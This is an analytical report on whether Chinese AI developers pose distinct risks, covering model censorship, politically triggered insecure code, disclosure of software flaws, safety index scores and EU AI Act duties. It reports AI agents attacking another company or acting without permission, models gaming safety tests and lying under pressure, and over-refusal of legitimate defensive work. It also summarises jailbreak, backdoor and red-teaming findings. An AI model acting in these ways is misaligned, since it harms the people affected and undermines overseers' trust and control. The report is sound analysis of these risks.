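The state's influence is easiest to see in what the models say about China. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. According to TechRepublic, DeepSeek V3.1 followed such narratives in only 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones on one set of questions, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

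That December, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, whose answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores can't be compared with September's because CAISI had added questions. In Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking only matched DeepSeek's R1-0528, released about half a year earlier, which doesn't fit well with Just Security's claim that the alignment deepens with every new Chinese model.

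Counting refusals misses much of the problem. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports how several models answered political questions. A Qwen model used the party's framing 94% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 78% of the time. Phi, a Western model included for comparison, mostly evaded the questions.

Refusals to criticize China can also look like a safety measure. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with information operations, compared how often 19 models complied with requests involving harmless political claims and claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests and 18% of the critical ones. Kimi K3's compliance rate was 64 percentage points lower for the critical requests. Claude Opus 5 complied with more of the critical requests (83%) than the harmless ones (70%). A tester who looked only at how often DeepSeek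 refused political requests might mistake its refusals for a safeguard against disinformation.

A filter on Moonshot's own service blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before Kimi K3 could answer them. People who download the weights don't get this filter, which can account for at most 27.5 of the 64 points. Researchers disagree about how much of the censorship is in the weights. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 stood out from mostly Western models on 100 questions about China, while a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. But CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself and still found the party's narratives. Changing hosts probably removes some of the censorship, and how much may depend on the topic and settings.

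Beijing can also influence models built by companies it has no power over. *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and English. They rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o. These figures don't measure how much more favourable the Chinese answers were, so they don't show that Claude is as biased as DeepSeek. The researchers suspected the training data, which includes a lot of Chinese state media. To test this, they trained one of Meta's Llama models on 6,400 state-scripted news items, and it then gave the more Beijing-friendly answer nearly 80% of the time.

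State media can affect a model even if the state gives its developer no orders. Chinese jurisdiction still seems to add some risk, because Chinese developers, unlike American ones, have a legal duty to uphold core socialist values, and CAISI's tests found large gaps between Chinese and American models.

### Does the censorship spread to other models?

Many American companies would rather train their own model on a Chinese model's outputs than use the Chinese model directly. In the summer of 2026, CTGT, a small AI company in San Francisco, tested whether censorship spreads this way. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash to train versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on financial tasks. Semafor reports that when asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of them, while the newly trained model described "internment-type facilities".

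*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a Hacker News post by CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, explains the method. His team wrote 152 pairs of questions, each with one about China and a similar one about somewhere else. One pair matched the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI models scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores differed by about 45 points between the China question and the other one. The new models stayed within one point of the American model they started from.

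This result is useful to a bank that wants a cheap financial model, but it is narrow. The training data contained nothing sensitive about China, so CTGT tested only whether censorship passes between models through unrelated text. Earlier experiments had found that traits can pass this way, mainly between models that began with the same weights. DeepSeek's model and gpt-oss began with different weights. Gorlla's team expected no transfer and plans to repeat the test on a Chinese base model such as Qwen. A model trained on DeepSeek's answers about Chinese history might well pick up the censorship.

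CTGT also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells customised models to financial firms and other regulated businesses, and Gorlla says these customers hesitate over anything derived from a Chinese model. CTGT doesn't currently use Chinese models in the products it sells, which reduces the conflict of interest. Semafor's writer infers that if censorship is this easy to remove, so are other guardrails. Arditi and colleagues' work on refusals supports that conclusion, but CTGT's work doesn't, because it started with an American model that never had the censorship.

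A model's answers about Tiananmen Square are very weak evidence of whether it could help someone make a pathogen or would resist being shut down. But they show that Chinese developers can train a model to behave as the state wants, which would be useful if the state wanted models protected against catastrophic misuse.

### Insecure code

Political training could have side effects on nonpolitical work. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the best-known evidence. The security company gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and varied a phrase in the instructions about whom the code was for, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, then had another AI model judge whether the code was secure. The judge was right about 91% of the time on a sample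 that a person had checked.

With no phrase added to the prompt, 19% of R1's programs had security flaws. That rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%; more precisely, it is 43%, or about eight percentage points.

Each version of the instructions produced 250 programs, so the Tibetan result means 68 were flawed, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also rests on 250 programs, chance alone would produce an increase this large in roughly one comparison in 70. CrowdStrike made 120 comparisons, so that one figure is weak evidence. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) also suspected CrowdStrike of picking its worst case, because it gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a banned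 spiritual movement, made the code significantly less secure, so the effect may be real, but its typical size is uncertain.

The experiment also doesn't show intent. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code for the party's enemies. It suggests emergent misalignment as an explanation, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly elsewhere. R1 may have learned to associate Uyghurs with something negative, which may then have affected its code. A more mundane possibility is that any alarming phrase distracts the model. CrowdStrike also tested the phrase "run by the Islamic State", which could help tell these explanations apart, but it didn't publish that result.

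R1's refusals are stronger evidence of political training. It declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after planning the whole program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the weights without any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch", but that term is exaggerated for a trained refusal. When the model refuses, the user at least knows that something is wrong.

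### Deliberate backdoors

Public evidence has not established a deliberate backdoor in any Chinese model. Semafor reports that American officials fear hidden backdoors that could send users' information to outsiders, but that nobody has produced solid evidence of one. CrowdStrike found a phrase that raises the rate of flawed code from 19% to 27%, but this isn't an example, since so small an increase would make a very unreliable backdoor.

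Testing cannot rule out a hidden trigger, so the lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring. But open weights are a poor place to hide one. The files stay public for years, so researchers can re-examine them with better tools, and a discovery could ruin the developer's business abroad. On a hosted service, a developer under state orders could alter the answers for one customer, who would have no copy of the model to examine. Chinese sabotage is therefore generally a greater concern when using a developer's API than when running downloaded weights.

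### Software flaws go to the state

China's rules on software flaws are the clearest case in which jurisdiction matters even if the model works perfectly. Since September 2021, Chinese companies have had to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a fix is available, and they may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker of the affected product.

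China's industry ministry has already penalized Alibaba for how it reported a security flaw. In late 2021 an Alibaba engineer found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software that millions of servers used, and properly followed the ordinary standards of security research by telling the American foundation that maintained the software. The ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

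The state's power over developers matters more when their models can find software flaws quickly. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it opened a public ledger of the flaws it had found with Chinese security teams. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* counts 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including flaws in operating systems and browser engines. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, 1,097 of them were of medium or high severity. Only 53 were public at the launch, and Z.ai was still notifying the affected projects about the rest.

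Z.ai later took the ledger off its website, where it now says that future findings will appear through state vulnerability databases. Colville sees this as a sign that disclosure depends on the government even when a company wants to be open. Z.ai had claimed that the ledger listed only flaws that were already public, which is hard to reconcile with the 53, unless the ledger listed the others without details. It is also unclear whether officials ordered the removal or Z.ai chose it as a precaution.

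The worry is that Chinese intelligence could learn of unrepaired flaws before foreign defenders do. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported in the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand* (2023) that the industry ministry's reports reach organisations that work with the Ministry of State Security. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, but American law does not generally require private researchers to report flaws to the government first. This evidence mainly concerns espionage, but it could also bear on catastrophic risk if the flaws were in power grids or hospitals and somebody exploited them.

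### Military ties

American officials have made several accusations about the developers' military ties, and the companies usually deny them:

- Z.ai: the Commerce Department put it on an export blacklist in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. The company said the decision had no factual basis.
- DeepSeek: a State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that it had willingly supported military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.
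- Alibaba: a White House memo, which the Financial Times described in November 2025, accused it of helping the military against American targets. Alibaba called the claims completely false.

The officials published little evidence for any of this, so outsiders can't judge it. There is better evidence that the military is interested in the technology. The Jamestown Foundation found Chinese papers on distilling models without detection, many by researchers at the People's Liberation Army, defence companies and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Distilled models are already used, or have been proposed, for surveillance, military and cyber operations. But military use of a model doesn't by itself show that its developer works for the military. Anyone can download Qwen, including army researchers, and Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military researchers had built a tool on Meta's Llama.

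American developers openly work for their own military. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Defence contracts are therefore no reason to treat Chinese developers as a separate category, at least for someone who isn't siding with either country.

The developers differ more in how safely they can refuse their governments. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The American government was willing to punish a refusal, but the company could refuse in public and go to court. No Chinese developer is known to have done anything similar.

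### Could the state stop a dangerous project?

The state's power over developers could reduce catastrophic risk as well as increase it, because the government can also order a company to stop. In November 2020, regulators halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the payments company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. The government also delayed chatbot launches in 2023. A comparable order to an American AI company would probably end up in court, and a dangerous training run might continue during the case.

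Lingua Sinica gives reasons to doubt that China would use its power this way. The government wants AI in 70% of society and the economy within two years, and provincial governments have a long record of ignoring safety rules that get in the way of growth. During the boom of the 1990s and 2000s, they widely flouted environmental rules. In late 2025, a self-driving test vehicle ran over two pedestrians in Hunan, although China already had several safety standards for such cars. The vehicle was from Hello, a bike-sharing company that had entered the self-driving business six months earlier.

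These examples are only partly relevant, because policing thousands of factories through local officials is much harder than contacting six well-known AI developers directly. The central government could very probably stop a training run that it knew about and wanted to stop.

The Chinese state might not learn of a problem in time to intervene. Internal deployment falls outside the Interim Measures, so officials would depend on the developer's own report or on an incident serious enough to trigger the reporting rules. They might also not want to intervene, though some people are trying to change that. On 30 September 2026, Zeng Yi, who directs a government-backed AI safety institute in Beijing, warned in *Study Times*, a newspaper for party officials, of a "Chernobyl moment". According to Colville, Zeng argued that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligent AI until it is guaranteed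 to be controllable. Tang Jie of Z.ai, however, has said that superintelligence is his company's goal.

The argument for a strong state also assumes that the dangerous project belongs to a company. If the army or the security services wanted the project, the state could use the same powers to continue it and keep it secret, and a worried developer would have no independent court to turn to.

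## Are Chinese developers a distinct risk category?

Chinese developers are a distinct risk category if knowing that a developer is Chinese should change a company's estimate of the risk of using a model, even when the company already knows how capable the model is, whether its weights are public, how well its safeguards work and what the developer has disclosed. Otherwise, "Chinese" is only a rough guide to those four facts, and the company would do better to check them directly.

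In symbols, let X stand for the four facts and H for some harm, such as a cyberattack that the model helps with. The category is distinct for that harm if

P(H | X, Chinese) ≠ P(H | X, not Chinese).

A developer's nationality can help predict risk even if it adds no information once a model's safeguards have been measured. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of Chinese models and 30% of Western ones have weak safeguards, and that the chance of serious harm is 10% for a model with weak safeguards and 2% for one with strong safeguards. Someone who knows only the developer's nationality should estimate the risk at 8.4% for a Chinese model and 4.4% for a Western one. Once a tester has measured the safeguards, the estimate becomes 10% if they are weak and 2% if they are strong, regardless of who built the model.

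The test measures what the label adds to an estimate, not what Chinese jurisdiction causes. If Chinese developers neglect some safeguards because their regulator doesn't ask for them, holding safeguards fixed hides the regulator's influence. The test is therefore more useful to someone choosing a model, or writing a rule about which models to restrict, than to a diplomat deciding what to ask Beijing to change.

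### Scores for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of Chinese and Western developers. For the summer edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zeng Yi of the Beijing safety institute, graded the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score. An A counts as 4.0 and an F as 0.

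| Company | Based in | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | UK (US-owned) | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
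| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The institute concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one", because one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed. But the three Chinese companies average 0.74, compared with 1.78 for the five American-owned ones. Most of that difference comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta, xAI and Mistral together average 0.77, almost the same as the Chinese companies. This shows that low scores are not peculiar to China, but it doesn't show that the two groups are alike, because these are the three weakest Western companies.

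The letters also exaggerate some small differences. Alibaba's D- and xAI's F are 0.22 points apart.

The current harms domain covers how models behave in safety tests, privacy, watermarking, military use and publicly reported incidents. In this domain, Z.ai and Alibaba come just behind the three leaders and ahead of Meta, xAI and Mistral. The three Chinese companies do worst on risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing. They all got an F, as did Mistral.

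### Is the index fair to Chinese companies?

Chinese industry insiders argue that their companies reduce risk in their own way and that nobody should judge them from a Western perspective, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026). Some of the indicators do fit Western companies better. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the ten on information sharing include reporting to the G7, signing the European Union's code of practice and completing the institute's own survey. A Chinese company could cooperate fully with its regulators and still score badly on all of these.

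The indicators about corporate disclosure and governance don't explain why Chinese companies trail the leaders. If we drop the two domains that contain them, convert the other four domain grades back into points and average those, the ranking stays the same, from Anthropic first to Mistral last, except that Z.ai and Alibaba now tie.

The institute also tried to correct for the difference in systems by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain. It says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect regulation rather than their own safety leadership, which suggests that the reviewers gave them credit for obeying the law. On watermarking, for example, it recorded all three Chinese companies as labelling AI-generated content because a national standard requires it, but found no text watermark at Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

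Other features of the assessment may raise Chinese companies' scores. Reviewers marked Western companies down for lawsuits, reported deaths and misuse that journalists had uncovered. A similar incident in China might never appear in the evidence given to reviewers. For DeepSeek and Z.ai, some reviewers counted the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers in the companies' favour, while others thought there was nothing to evaluate.

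Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not return the survey. Returning it was one of ten indicators in one of six domains. If every indicator counted equally, moving from the bottom mark to the top on this one would add about 0.07 points to a company's overall score. That could have lifted xAI from an F to a D-, which starts at 0.7, but DeepSeek would still have failed. Companies that didn't respond may also have lost points on other indicators, because the survey asked about matters such as external testing that they may not have disclosed elsewhere. That loss seems to have been small, since Z.ai answered, Alibaba didn't, and their scores differ by 0.01. However, Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, which would not have raised its score.

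Mistral complained that the method penalises open models. Axios also notes that the panel includes several people deeply worried about advanced AI. That may have made the grades harsher, but there is no obvious reason it would affect Chinese companies more than others. The index is probably a fair guide to who tests and documents catastrophic risks. It provides little evidence about whether a company that publishes nothing is careful in private, and its evidence predates Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 and the attack on Hugging Face.

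### Matched pairs

Comparing Chinese companies with Anthropic mixes nationality with everything else that separates them. DeepSeek and Mistral make a better pair. Both publish the weights of their strongest models, neither has a safety framework, and the institute found no public mention of outside testing before release at either. xAI is the obvious Western match for a Chinese developer with a poor safety record. The index reports how models from these companies did on several public tests:

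| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Z.ai GLM-5.1 | Mistral Large 3 | xAI Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: resists harmful requests (1 is best) | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| AIR-Bench: refuses what laws and company policies forbid (1 is best) | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Agent red-teaming: attacks succeed (0 is best) | 90.9 | 75.8 | 90.9 | 90.1 |
| Hazardous virology questions not refused (0 is best) | 100.0 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 43.9 |
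| MASK: lies under pressure (0 is best) | 32.6 | 15.8 | 58.6 | 48.3 |

DeepSeek's model did as well as Mistral's or better on every test. Attackers succeeded about equally often against agents built on the DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI models. xAI's Grok was much more likely than either Chinese model to refuse dangerous virology questions, but it also lied more. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 0.5% of the virology questions, the same share as Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max, even though its developer, Google, is near the top of the index.

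These matches are imperfect. Mistral Large 3 dates from December 2025 and is probably less capable than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so if their safeguards were equally weak, DeepSeek's model would be more dangerous. A model can also get a high refusal score by refusing too much. GLM-5.1 scored a high 0.94 on AIR-Bench but only 0.46 on XSTest, which checks whether a model balances caution with helpfulness. The other three models scored at least 0.90 on XSTest.

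DeepSeek looks worse when compared with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, because the American models in CAISI's 2025 tests, including gpt-oss, resisted jailbreaks far better as a group than DeepSeek's did. But this is a difference in safeguards, which a tester can measure without knowing where the developer is based.

Nationality still affects who can make the developers in these pairs cooperate. xAI has an agreement with CAISI for testing before release, and California can compel it to report incidents. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power to seek access to general-purpose models on the European market. Mistral can hardly leave that market because it is based there, while DeepSeek could stop offering its service in Europe and carry on. These differences could matter a lot for testing a model that is still inside the company, but they matter little once someone has downloaded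 and tested it.

### The argument for a separate category

The argument for treating Chinese developers separately runs roughly as follows:

1. No body outside China can get access to a Chinese developer's unreleased models or force it to correct a fault.
2. Chinese developers publish the weights of highly capable models with weak safeguards.
3. If something goes badly wrong inside a Chinese developer, outsiders may never find out.
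4. Developers elsewhere do not combine these three features.
5. Chinese developers therefore pose a distinct risk.

The conclusion needs the fourth premise, which people who make this argument usually leave unstated. Mistral publishes weights with weak safeguards, and OpenAI took days to notice that its own agents had attacked another company, so only the combination of these problems could set Chinese developers apart.

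### Access and correction

The best reply to the first premise is that Chinese authorities can force a correction. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market, a power CAISI does not have over OpenAI. Beijing could also stop a company from publishing weights. Because it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not see releasing them as an unacceptable risk. This assumes that officials considered the risk before each release, and there is no public evidence that they did.

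What Chinese regulators test for matters as much as how much power they have. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Most people abroad would find the question harmless, but sample test questions for Chinese developers treat such efforts as a threat to national unity. Testing for this gives foreigners little assurance that a model will handle questions about pathogens safely.

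American oversight is also weaker than the premise implies. None of the nine companies in the index had publicly commissioned outside experts to verify its dangerous-capability tests, and most access for outside evaluators is voluntary. But the American government can act quickly. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department cited national security and ordered the company to suspend it under an export-control directive. The American and Chinese governments can therefore both stop a release, regardless of what their testing bodies can require.

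The difference in access is likely to grow. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The auditor will check whether the company has met its obligations under the state's law, including following its own safety framework. This is a narrower check than whether its models are safe. Still, no Chinese rule requires anything similar for catastrophic risks.

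The first premise is therefore true of foreign evaluators and unreleased models, but it is false if it means that nobody can stop a Chinese developer.

### Open weights and weak safeguards

Western companies publish weights too. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* lists Meta's Llama, open families from OpenAI and Google, and Inkling, the first model from the American start-up Thinking Machines. But OpenAI and Google keep their most capable models on their own servers, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have published theirs. Someone who wants the most capable model they can run without a company monitoring its use will probably choose a Chinese one.

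Anyone can examine those models, which is an advantage over a closed model with the same faults. Chinese open weights have also helped defenders. When Hugging Face was investigating the attack on its systems, a closed American model misclassified its requests as hacking and refused them. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. But examining a model doesn't remove its dangers. If a test shows that a published model is good at writing exploits, attackers can read the result as easily as defenders.

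Publishing weights doesn't explain all the weak safeguards. In late 2025 Lingua Sinica reported that researchers had got recipes for drugs, poisons and explosives from Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max, a closed model, using a trick that had stopped working on ChatGPT long before. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after they tried one of the prompts on ChatGPT. Alibaba seems to have improved since. Its Qwen3.6-Max scored 0.99 on HarmBench, level with GPT-5.5, though its virology result was as bad as DeepSeek's. The developer's nationality was a poor guide to that change, which a new test revealed at once.

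Chinese policy on open weights may also change. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect Beijing to settle on three tiers. Companies could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. If that happened, foreign evaluators could no longer download the strongest Chinese models, which would weaken the second premise and make the first and third matter more.

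### Hidden failures

The third premise is the hardest to answer because it concerns what nobody has disclosed. The usual reply is that American companies can hide accidents too. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese labs have no whistleblower policy, but this is also common in the West. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published one. Chinese companies are also not always silent about accidents. The reviewers credited Alibaba with properly handling an incident in which an agent had acted without permission.

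Even so, the same silence can mean different things in the two countries. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each had a 50% chance of a serious accident last year. Suppose also that an accident would become public 80% of the time in the United States, through the company, a victim, an employee or a court, but only 30% of the time in China. Neither company has reported anything. The chance that the American one had an accident is then

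0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%,

and the chance for the Chinese one is

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%.

The two companies disclosed the same amount and were equally likely to have an accident, yet their nationality changes the estimate. The size of the gap depends on the invented percentages, but its direction depends only on whether accidents are more likely to stay secret in China. Colville's account of the reporting rules and the decline in public information about emergencies makes that plausible. Chinese developers therefore pass the test of distinctness here, but only for risks that outsiders cannot observe.

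This should lower confidence in a Chinese developer's clean record. It gives no reason to think that Chinese developers have more accidents.

### Chinese models trail American ones

One objection to treating Chinese developers as a distinct risk is that the most dangerous abilities tend to appear first in American laboratories. The best Chinese open-weight models trail by roughly four to eight months on most government measurements, and the worst known incidents of 2026 involved American AI agents. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans keep describing China as catching up even though evaluations consistently show it behind. She thinks anxiety about losing a race leads people to overreact to selective evidence. If she is right, some of the concern about Chinese developers is actually about competition.

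The objection to a separate category for Chinese developers is strong for loss of control. The first AI that can escape its developer's supervision will most likely come from a developer with the most capable models. A separate category would therefore direct attention to the wrong companies, unless Chinese labs are keeping much stronger models secret.

The argument that Chinese models pose less risk because they are less capable is much weaker for deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs a model that will help. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American model, tested without its safeguards, completed it in seven of ten. If the public version's safeguards stopped more than about 86% of attempts, the American model's success rate would fall below 10%, and the attacker would do better with Kimi K3.

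That calculation is crude, because the one-in-ten success rate is very uncertain and an attacker who finds a reliable jailbreak for the American model could reuse it until the company notices. But it shows that the weaker model's advantage comes from its missing safeguards, so a Western open-weight model of the same ability would serve the attacker just as well.

Some dangerous behaviour is appearing in both American and Chinese models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

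### Chinese developers differ from one another

Treating Chinese developers as one category is less useful if they have little in common. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes four Chinese families of open-weight models with distinct features. Since then, the companies have also handled safety differently. For example, Z.ai staged a release, and DeepSeek was candid about its agents. A rule aimed at open weights would hardly affect ByteDance.

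The index supports this objection less than one might expect. The Chinese companies' scores lie within 0.41 points of each other, while the American-owned companies' scores span two full points. The Chinese companies are therefore fairly similar in what they publish and how they govern themselves, though the index leaves out Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance. They differ more in how their models behave. GLM-5.1 lied under pressure half as often as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Alibaba's closed model resisted harmful requests far better than DeepSeek's open one. A buyer who avoided all Chinese models, or trusted them all because one did well, would ignore differences that are easy to measure.

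### Other ways to draw the line

Three other categories would each capture some of what worries people about Chinese developers:

| Category | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Models that nobody can recall or monitor, from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Mistral and others | Closed models with weak safeguards; accidents before release |
| Weak safeguards | Models that readily help attackers, open or closed | What users can do after removing the safeguards; accidents inside the company |
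| Undisclosed internal deployment | Unreleased models that could escape, sabotage work or attack others | Misuse of models that are already public |

Open-weight release is the easiest criterion to apply, since anyone can see whether a company has published its weights. On its own it is too broad, because it would put a small translation model in the same category as Kimi K3. Adding a threshold for dangerous ability, which evaluators can measure themselves, would exclude most such models. The category would then cover most of the Chinese models that worry CAISI and UK AISI, as well as any open-weight American or European model that reached the same level.

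Weak safeguards matter most for closed models, because their developers can maintain the protections. A risk category based on weak safeguards would include xAI, whose Grok users reportedly made sexual images of real people, including minors. Safeguards are a less stable basis for a rule on open-weight models, because a model could pass the test and have its refusal training removed within hours. A strict rule could also make models refuse legitimate work, as the closed American model did for Hugging Face.

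A risk category based on undisclosed internal deployment would have included the unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. American companies also look least reassuring in this category. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished only after broad internal use of the model. Meta said that its outside tests were complete before broad internal use, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify. But outsiders cannot see which companies belong in the category. They have to ask, and a company with something to hide can decline to answer.

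Where a model runs also matters, mostly for espionage. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argues in Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate* that this risk depends on who owns and operates the server. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* warns that Zhipu models built into the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf may process millions of fragments of American companies' code. By Sacks' reasoning, that code could reach China only if a Chinese company controls the servers. Her argument does not address the risk that a model writes insecure code or helps with an attack.

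Both sides have a commercial interest in whether Chinese developers are treated as a separate category. Anthropic, which competes with them, opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants measures against copying by companies in "an authoritarian state seeking to overtake the US at the frontier". *Regulate, Don't Ban* calls these measures an indirect way of eliminating competitors, and proposes testing every sufficiently capable model for the same dangers wherever it comes from. Anthropic's post also supports testing all sufficiently capable models. On the other side, many of the 179 companies that signed a letter against restrictions depend on open models.

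For models that people can download, a rule based on capability and openness would do nearly everything a rule based on nationality could, and would also cover a dangerous model from Mistral or Meta. For unreleased models, the relevant distinction is whether independent outsiders can see inside the company. At present they mostly cannot see inside the Chinese developers, with Z.ai's two-week trial as a partial exception, but the same may be true of Mistral. If Moonshot gave METR the access that OpenAI has given it, most of the reason for putting Moonshot in a separate category would disappear. Some would remain, because the Chinese government could order Moonshot to withdraw the access, or to withhold information in a way that METR might not be able to detect.

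## What could bring Chinese developers under outside evaluation?

Moonshot could invite METR in tomorrow, but no Chinese developer is known to have gone further in that direction than Z.ai did with its two-week trial. Most proposals therefore rely on governments that have a law, a market or something to bargain with. Each would supply different parts of what it means to answer to an evaluator:

| Route | Access | Legal duty | Publication | Consequence |
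|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | On demand, mostly after release | Yes | Little | Yes, within Europe |
| US testing followed by restrictions | None | None for the developer | Yes | Loss of American business |
| Ten-government testing network | None | None | Yes, if members publish joint tests | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | None | None | Perhaps shared standards | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | None | None | Only to the other government | None |

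### When the EU AI Act applies

Article 2 of the AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it there in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, and the Act's recitals say this can be done by direct download. A company in Beijing that publishes weights as part of its business is therefore probably subject to the Act once Europeans can download them, even if it has no office or paying customers in Europe.

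A developer could try to avoid these duties by clearly excluding Europe in its licence. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the duties would then pass to whoever built the model into a product for the European market.

Another provision of Article 2 covers AI systems outside the EU whose output people use inside it. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* explains what this could mean for European companies whose Chinese subsidiaries use DeepSeek or Kimi. The provision concerns systems, so it doesn't determine whether DeepSeek has the duties of a model provider.

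Those duties depend on the model. Every provider must respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. It must also write technical documentation and inform companies that build on its model, though open models can be exempt from these two duties. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", as Arab48 notes. The provider of such a model, open or closed, must also test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure from intruders. A provider of such a model based outside the EU also needs a representative there.

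The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model on which it built R1. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need 1.8 × 10²⁵ and would exceed it. The largest Chinese models of 2026 have probably crossed the line, and the Commission can also designate a model below it that is just as capable.

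The duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The later deadline applies to R1 but not to DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, which came out after the duties began.

### What the Commission can do now

Until August 2026, the European Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a hacking model, but that Anthropic had not given it access to Mythos after four or five meetings.

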